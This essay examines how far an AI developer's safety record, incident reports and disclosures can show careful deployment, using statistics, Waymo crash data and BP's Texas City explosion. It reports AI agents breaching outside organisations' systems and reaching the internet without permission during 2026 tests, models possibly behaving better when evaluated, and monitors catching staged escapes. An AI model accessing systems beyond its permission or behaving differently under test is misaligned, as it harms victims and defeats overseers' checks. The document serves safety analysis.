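# Whether an AI company's safety record is a credible signal of responsible deployment, and how racing weakens it

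## What outsiders want to know and what they can observe

AI developers are companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer's safety record is what the public knows of its past incidents, its test results and the promises it has kept or broken. Outsiders who want to know how careful a developer is include a hospital choosing a chatbot supplier, an official enforcing a reporting law, a fund manager reading a share prospectus and a rival deciding how long to spend on testing. They can't watch the developer at work, so they judge it by its record. They also have to allow for competition. Developers are in a race when being first or ahead is so valuable that spending time on safety could mean losing a large advantage, and a company under that pressure has reason to look more careful than it is.

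Outsiders face what economists call information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal knows something important that the other cannot check. A used-car seller, for example, knows the car's faults, but the buyer does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes users, insurers, investors and policymakers as being in the buyer's position toward frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems. It warns of adverse selection, in which poor sellers drive out good ones. Careful developers pay for safety work, careless ones can make similar claims for less, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful ones more. Safety claims also have commercial value. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its safety-mindedness, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback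 from runaway AI*.

### Why the gap is wide for general-purpose AI

Miles Brundage had set out the difficulty earlier, before the US election of 2024. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, asked what it would take to show that a developer poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that:

- the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that thieves could;
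- its statements about evaluating and reducing risks are complete and accurate;
- its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate;
- it has no plan to harm others on purpose, and any change of plan would show early enough for others to respond.

Responsible deployment is hard to demonstrate because AI models have so many uses. The same model can draft a contract or help write malware, so inspecting it does not establish what it will do for a particular customer. Companies also take a risk when they offer proof, because the details that would convince a sceptic may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage notes that verification can fail even for a much narrower technology and cites Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road.

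An AI model may behave better when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus includes a warning that Claude, the company's family of models, might alter its behaviour when it detects or infers an evaluation. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a model can come to behave better under test without anyone at the developer intending it.

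Much of the relevant activity also happens before a model is released, or without any release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models. Anthropic staff widely used one model, Mythos Preview, during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour window for stress-testing its behaviour. Outsiders know this because Anthropic published it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, and least about models kept for internal use, although some developers are highly transparent and protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some information.

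The gap between what outsiders want to know and what they can observe may widen if companies stop releasing their most capable models. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, however, and companies have a commercial reason to release these models, since a model that nobody outside can use earns no direct revenue.

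Regulators have more power than customers but begin with much the same information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

Rivals want to know about a company's precautions for a different reason. Brundage argues that a developer finds it easier to take precautions when it knows its competitors are taking them, and that without this knowledge companies will cut corners to avoid falling behind. He sees some hope of providing it, since inspectors have verified nuclear arms treaties at weapons facilities, and they routinely visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' secrets.

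### Competence, intention and constraint

A developer deploys its models in a trustworthy way when it can tell whether a model is safe enough to release, wants to hold back a model that isn't, and is free to do so. A company can meet two of these conditions and fail the third.

Competence is in doubt even at companies that spend heavily on safety. Brundage and colleagues point to limits on developers' ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar warning in the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company said its ability to measure its models' alignment, meaning how far they pursue what people intend, "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. It also described its release decisions as judgement calls and did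 not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The used-car comparison is therefore limited, because developers don't know some of what outsiders want to know about their models and couldn't disclose it even if they were completely candid.

Intention concerns what the people in charge would do if a test came back badly and nobody outside knew.

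Constraint refers to the pressures that keep a company from acting on good intentions. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a collective action problem that keeps even well-meaning companies from adopting better practices. The pressure can also reach a company's safety team, whose managers may want a narrower review or an early sign-off to meet a launch date. Corporate law can loosen the constraint somewhat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but outsiders can only guess how often they will.

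An accident caused by a lack of skill can look much the same from outside as one caused by competitive pressure, but the chance of a repeat differs. A company that lacked skill may learn from the accident, while one whose managers knew better but had a competitor a month behind them may well do the same thing again. Replacing the managers would not remove the pressure from that competitor.

### Four kinds of evidence

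For Rosenstock, a signal is anything observable that carries information about a company, including what the company does not say or do. Companies cannot choose which of their visible acts outsiders will treat as signals. The evidence about AI developers falls into four kinds: outcomes, process, promises and findings by others.

Outcomes are the incidents that do or don't happen. They are closest to what people care about, but an outsider sees an incident only if somebody reports it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public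 learned of the recent incidents only through developers, breached companies, government evaluators and independent researchers. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The number of public incidents therefore depends both on how often a company's systems go wrong and on how readily those failures become public.

Process evidence concerns how a developer works, including what it tests before release, what safeguards it runs, and who can stop a launch. Developers publish much of it in system cards, the reports they release with their models. This evidence is plentiful, but the company usually writes it. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely establish from public documents the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also report scores on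 alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. Even an honestly reported score could therefore mislead readers.

Promises include safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers name the dangerous capabilities they test for and say what they will do if they find them. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements also reliably behave better. Brundage and colleagues (2020), in *Toward trustworthy AI development*, accordingly called for claims that outsiders can verify and hold developers to. Charnock and colleagues are not very worried about deception in written reports, because regulators can return to the text if a claim later proves false. But that deters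 a developer only if somebody can discover the falsehood, which they concede is difficult without access to the internal models. Keeping a promise that requires sacrifice is better evidence than the wording of any policy.

Outside findings come from government institutes, independent researchers, journalists and courts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work can reveal facts that a company missed or would have preferred to omit. Its independence depends on the terms under which it is done, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope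 and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Full audits, which involve deeper access, aim to reduce that influence.

### How far a signal should move a belief

The likelihood ratio gives a common measure for all this evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the developer is careful, divided by its probability if the developer is careless:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | careful) ÷ P(evidence | careless)

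To update the odds that a developer is careful, an observer multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A signal is credible if its ratio is clearly above 1, meaning that a careful developer is clearly more likely to send it than a careless one.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that a careful developer has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a publicly known serious incident, and a careless developer has a 90% chance. (These figures are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.) A clean year is then about 1.09 times as likely for a careful developer as for a careless one (0.98 ÷ 0.90). After a clean year, the odds that the developer is careful are 1.09 to 1, which is a probability of about 52% (1.09 ÷ 2.09). The probability rises by only two percentage points because serious incidents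 are uncommon at both kinds of company.

Suppose the developer does something that half of careful developers would do but only a tenth of careless ones would. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds that the developer is careful rise from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1, or from a 50% probability to about 83%.

| What the observer sees | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
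|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year with no known serious incident | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% |
| A year with at least one | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 17% |
| The telling act | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| No such act | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |

The result also depends on the starting belief. A sceptic who starts at 20% moves to about 21% after the clean year and to about 56% after the telling act.

Striking evidence can have a ratio close to 1. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risk factors, including threats to humanity, while its rival SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250. The length is weak evidence of conscientiousness, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A careless company with thorough lawyers could also produce a long list. Likewise, if a dangerous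 developer would pass a safety test about as often as a safe one, passing is little evidence of safety, however demanding the test looks.

Dividing developers into careful and careless is a simplification, since companies differ by degree and one may be careful about biological weapons but lax about its own agents. Observers will also disagree about the probabilities. But to write them down, each observer has to say what a careless company would have done in the same position, a step that people who praise a good record often skip.

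An outsider can then ask what a developer's record shows when each incident, test, promise and outside finding is weighted by its ratio, and how racing changes those ratios. Competition can push a ratio toward 1 by leading careful developers to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, or by giving careless ones more reason to imitate the signs of care. It could also push ratios away from 1 if customers paid more for safety they could verify. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage over their competitors.

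## How much a clean record can prove

Developers' safety records are rarely complete, but even a complete, honest record with no serious accidents would support a weaker conclusion than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

Surgeons also have to judge clean records when they try new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. They recommended a rule that the statistician Hanley had described in 1983. If none of n patients has a particular complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk per patient is at most about 3/n.

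The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of an accident in one trial, and suppose that it is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is good for n above 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact answer of 14%.

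Suppose a developer goes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, without a catastrophe. The upper bound on its catastrophe rate is then 3/1,000 a day, or about 1.1 a year, so the record excludes only rates higher than that. It would take 30 clean years to exclude rates above one a decade, and 300 to exclude rates above one a century.

The bound is a worst case that fits the data, but it is easily mistaken for an estimate. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major injury to a blood vessel. The bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations because the series had different numbers of patients. Similarly, a developer with 100 clean days has a bound of about 11 catastrophes a year, ten times the bound for a developer with 1,000 clean days, but that doesn't make it ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have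 been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds, so adding up the bounds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents would overstate the total risk.

A record of 1,000 clean days is only slightly better at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones than the single clean year considered earlier. A developer whose systems would cause a catastrophe once in a hundred years has a 97% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one, and a developer ten times as dangerous has a 76% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, compared with 1.09 for the single year.

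### Even odds after a clean run

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants need to exclude far smaller risks. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone could conclude about such software after, say, 1,000 hours without a failure.

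They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of no failure during a time t is e^(−λt). They then used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about λ) and revises it in light of the data. For an observer with no other knowledge, they chose a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. After a clean period t₀, high rates become implausible and low ones remain. Averaging over the remaining rates gives:

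P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 clean days, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%. The same formula gives 73% for one more clean year and 9% for another 10,000 days. The chances are no higher because even a system that fails once every 1,000 days on average has a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without a failure.

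Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this prior is rather unrealistic, and statisticians do not agree on how to represent ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has yet happened. Another conventional prior, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the 50% to 71% on the same data. The paper recommends putting what one knows into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

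The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior, meaning what the observer believed before the test, as Littlewood and Strigini showed with an example. An observer has seen software run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. One prior that allows this conclusion already gives a 45.8% chance of a million clean hours before the test begins, so the test adds only about four percentage points. Another prior that allows it starts at 49.9%.

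Some fields do have good grounds for a strong prior. A bridge designer has a well-tested theory, can build in extra strength and can change a trusted design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini argued that each of these helps less with software, where failures come from odd combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), they judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that made doubts about the testing apparatus more important. They also denied having set a fixed limit for all systems, and gave more weight to evidence that a program might contain no faults at all. Such evidence could help with a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system. It is hard to see how it could help with a general-purpose AI model, since the developer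 usually publishes a list of the model's remaining faults.

### When the model, its use and its users change

The calculations so far assume that the system stays the same. But frontier developers release new models within weeks of one another, so a 1,000-day record covers several generations, and only the last part of it concerns the model now in use. If that model has been out for 30 days, its own clean record rules out only rates above about 35 catastrophes a year, and nobody expected rates that high.

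An observer could instead treat each model as another product of the same company and ask how often its products turn out well, an argument Littlewood and Strigini also considered. If n projects out of n have succeeded, and the observer began with no view about the success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten trouble-free releases, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of trouble with the eleventh. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. For AI models, the assumption is weakest for the most serious risks. A model too weak to break into a computer network has a clean record on network break-ins, but that record is no evidence about a stronger successor.

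Developers also improve their safeguards, so a later model may be safer than its predecessors. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Some faults also take a very long time to appear. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

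A rate also requires a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could have gone wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows the difference this makes for driverless cars. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The paper warns against comparing these figures directly, because its incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while its mileage covered only California and only 48 months.

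Nobody has settled what the equivalent of a mile would be for a general-purpose AI model. It could be a conversation, an hour of work by an agent or a task with access to sensitive systems. The choice matters because use can grow quickly. Suppose a developer's agents worked a million hours last year without a catastrophe and will work ten million next year. If exposure is measured in years, the clean record excludes rates above three catastrophes a year, but if it is measured in hours, the same record is compatible with up to 30 next year.

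The conditions of use have to stay stable too. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. An AI model that has only answered questions may get access to a company's email and payments the next month, and criminals may learn new ways to misuse it. Even a long record under heavy use can end badly. The Bell telephone system's switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

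### Waymo's counted miles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, comes much closer to meeting these conditions. It publishes its mileage by city and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Its latest peer-reviewed study appears to be Kusano and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The study sorted crashes into eleven types and based its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. By Waymo's own account, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of who was at fault.

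The study is Waymo's own research, so outside confirmation matters. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's advantage in crashes of all kinds ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Differences in how crashes qualify for a police report may explain part of that gap, but the gap still shows why a record from one place may not apply in another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer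 for bodily injury than for the overall driving population.

The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage, so it covers every company that files federal crash reports. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

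Claims about deaths are harder to support, even for Waymo. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims. They used the same reasoning as the rule of three for the first claim in the table. All figures are for 95% confidence.

| Claim about driverless cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
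|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no failures to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

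A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars' safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test-driving them before release.

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. According to Waymo's safety data page, the second figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers at the national average would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.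 Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its cars are no deadlier than that average. The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorcycles and every kind of road, while Waymo's cars keep to pre-mapped city streets, as Quartz (2026) notes.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that models like RAND's rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution, and it matters little for the table's larger figures, which assume about 100 failures each. It matters more where they applied the same formulas to much safer cars. To show that cars are 50% safer than human drivers, for example,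 their method requires a distance in which only about six failures would be expected. The safety engineer Phil Koopman has called the RAND paper dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that its questions and calculations had not aged, and that it was consistent with what Littlewood and Strigini had found for aircraft software more than two decades earlier. RAND thought safety could not be proved before release. Waymo has since driven farther than RAND's hypothetical fleet could have in a decade, but largely by carrying passengers, so the proof of its safety on injuries came after release.

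### Texas City

A safety record can be complete, quantified and improving, and still measure the wrong thing. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP did so and paid for it, with former U.S. secretary of state James Baker as its head. The panel interviewed staff, visited refineries, ran surveys and studied company documents (Rodriguez et al., 2011).

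The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns the fires, explosions and leaks that come from losing control of dangerous chemicals. BP had emphasised personal safety and cut its injury rates significantly. The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too (quoted in Izundu's report in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). The panel found material deficiencies at all five of the company's US refineries.

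BP's injury figures had really improved, and nothing in the panel's finding suggests they were false, but managers drew a conclusion from them about a different kind of accident. A developer could make the same mistake by treating a drop in offensive replies or user complaints as evidence that it could contain an agent or keep thieves from copying a model. The people, tools and skills that reduce the first kind of failure may be of little use against the second.

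### Near misses and small failures

Safety engineers respond to this pessimism by studying smaller failures, which happen more often than disasters. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post about the RAND report on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from killing anyone. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

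The statistics support him. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate of any kind of event to within 20% takes about 96 events. Human drivers take 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths but only 125 million to cause 96 reported injuries.

An example shows how much this could help in judging AI developers. Suppose that a careless developer's agents escape their permitted limits 40 times a year, a careful developer's agents do so four times, and one escape in 400 ends in a catastrophe. The careless developer would then have a catastrophe about once in ten years, and the careful one about once in a hundred. An honest count of one year's escapes would almost certainly show which developer was more careful, while a year without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence.

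Small failures are evidence about disasters only if the two have causes in common. Bishop could infer deaths from crashes because the protective equipment would stay in the cars. Thomas (2016) replied in the same discussion that the driverless cars would also have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Slips and falls at a refinery are not good evidence about the risk of an explosion, since they are not an early stage of one. An agent's escape from its network restrictions is better evidence about disasters, because many of the worst accidents people fear would begin that way. The 2026 breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are therefore informative, although none was a catastrophe. They showed that containment can fail on real systems, a possibility that no number of months without an incident could have ruled out.

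Near misses are even more useful when someone tests the last safeguard separately. Suppose that ten times a year an agent gets past every barrier except a final monitor, which stops it each time. On its own, one year without a catastrophe is consistent with an underlying rate of up to three a year. If testers then stage 3,000 escapes and the monitor catches them all, its failure rate is, by the rule of three, at most one in 1,000. With ten real escapes a year, that would mean at most about one catastrophe a century.

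This result depends on staged escapes being as hard to catch as real ones, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could guard against another's mistakes. The versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Similarly, if an agent has already defeated several barriers, its escape is probably unusually hard for the monitor to catch too.

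## What companies report about their own incidents

A count of small failures separates careful developers from careless ones only if it is honest and complete, and the company itself usually does the counting. An incident reaches the public record if someone detects it and someone who knows about it then makes it public. On average:

reported incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

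The last term is the chance that a detected incident becomes public. The table applies the formula to two imaginary developers.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents in a year | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of disclosure once detected | 90% | 30% |
| Reported incidents, on average | 7.2 | 2.7 |

The careless developer has three times as many incidents as the careful one, but each has a 9% chance of reaching the public (30% × 30%), compared with 72% for the careful developer. As a result, the careless developer reports fewer than half as many incidents and looks safer.

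Suppose an outsider learns that a developer reported three incidents or fewer last year. If the outsider takes the record as complete, the developer looks almost certainly careful, because a company averaging 10 incidents has so few in about 1% of years and a company averaging 30 practically never does. An outsider who knew the reporting rates would reach the opposite conclusion. The careful developer reports three or fewer in about 7% of years and the careless one in about 71%, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.1, and a belief that started at 50% falls to 9%. (Both calculations assume that incidents happen independently, so that the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution.)

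Better monitoring can also make a record look worse. If the careless developer raised its chance of detecting each incident to 80% and changed nothing else, it would report 7.2 incidents a year instead of 2.7, and readers of the public record would think it had become more dangerous.

Outsiders don't know either rate for any real developer, but they can estimate the two combined from incidents that come to light another way. If journalists and victims uncover ten incidents and the company had already announced eight of them, roughly 80% of incidents of that kind reach the public through the company. The estimate will be too high if the incidents they uncover are also the hardest for a company to miss or hide.

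### The unravelling argument

Economists have an argument for why companies should end up disclosing even bad news. Sanford Grossman, in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or keep quiet. Buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, which gives sellers a reason to disclose.

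Suppose five developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents last year, and each can publish its true number, which anyone can verify, or publish nothing. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume each had the average, which is 4, so the developers with 0 and 2 incidents gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume 6, the average of the other three, so the developer with 4 publishes too. That raises the assumed number to 7, so the developer with 6 publishes. The developer with 8 has no reason to publish, but outsiders can identify it as the worst because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, outsiders wouldn't need reporting laws, because companies would publish their numbers to avoid being mistaken for worse ones.

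The argument depends on outsiders knowing that each company has something to disclose, and with incidents they usually don't know this. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a given developer discovered a serious incident last quarter, and that half of the developers who discovered one would conceal it. Of every 100 developers, 80 are silent because they have nothing to report and 10 are silent because they are hiding an incident. The chance that a silent developer is hiding one is therefore 10/90, or about 11%, whereas a developer that disclosed an incident would remove all doubt. The rarer outsiders think incidents are, the less suspicious silence looks. A developer can also avoid discovering intrusions by never searching its logs, and then truthfully say that it knows of none.

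The argument also depends on outsiders being able to check what companies disclose. A victim can confirm that a particular incident happened, but nobody can easily confirm that there were no others. If a company has eight incidents and publishes two, its report looks the same to outsiders as a complete report from a company that had two.

Finally, people have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) with a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. The game removed both of the earlier problems, since receivers knew that the sender had a number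 and could trust any number they saw. If unravelling worked perfectly, only a sender with a 1 would keep quiet, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they were not shown. Suppose, for illustration, that receivers guess 2.5 whenever a number is withheld. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by withholding it, and receivers overestimate the hidden numbers, which average about 1.5, by about one point. When players were asked what they expected of each other, the senders who expected receivers to be lenient were the ones who withheld more. Their expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible choice.

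The finding about receivers applied when they lacked repeated feedback, and people who judge AI developers get very little feedback. Someone who wrongly takes a developer's silence for a clean record finds out only if a journalist or a victim uncovers what the company left out. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A regulator could do this for AI by requiring every developer to report each quarter how many incidents it had found, even if it had found none.

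### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from four developers entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent later reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, though no patient records were found. Irregular, an Israeli company that runs security tests for AI developers, was involved in cases at all four developers. All dates in the table are in 2026.

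| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20, though a team saw warning signs in late May | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | By September | By September | September | Reported by The Hacker News; OpenAI has apologised |
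| OpenAI: Irregular's test | By early August | By August 4 | August 4 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki and other sites | By early September | Before the press report | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a software library service | May | By September | By mid-September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
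| Meta: one outside service | By early August | By August 5, from Irregular | August 5 | The Information, then Meta |
| Google: three companies | May | End of July, from Irregular | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach appears prompt when measured from July 20, the day it connected its agents to the intrusion. The next day OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role and called the breach an unprecedented cyber incident. A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that in late May, about eight weeks earlier than July 20, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand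 the significance of what that team had seen. An employee can therefore see a problem without anyone who could stop or disclose it knowing about it.

The Irregular cases allow a better comparison between developers than usual, because a similar fault in the testing set-up exposed all four companies to much the same embarrassment at about the same time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, told Irregular and the victims on July 27, and published on July 30. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular case on August 4. Meta disclosed its case on August 5, but only after the news site The Information reported it earlier that day, according to The Straits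 Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google did not disclose its case for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked about it.

Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence of care, because it came six days after the discovery and no journalist had forced it. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a careless developer with good advisers might have published too. Irregular and the victims already knew, so the story might well have come out anyway. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had also made it less damaging for the next company to report bad news, and Anthropic could point to ways in which its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's.

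Meta's behaviour is harder to judge because outsiders don't know when it learned of the breach. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Irregular told Meta about the breach and that Meta planned to publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta had a good reason to be silent if it had known for only two days and was still investigating, but a much weaker one if it had known for two weeks.

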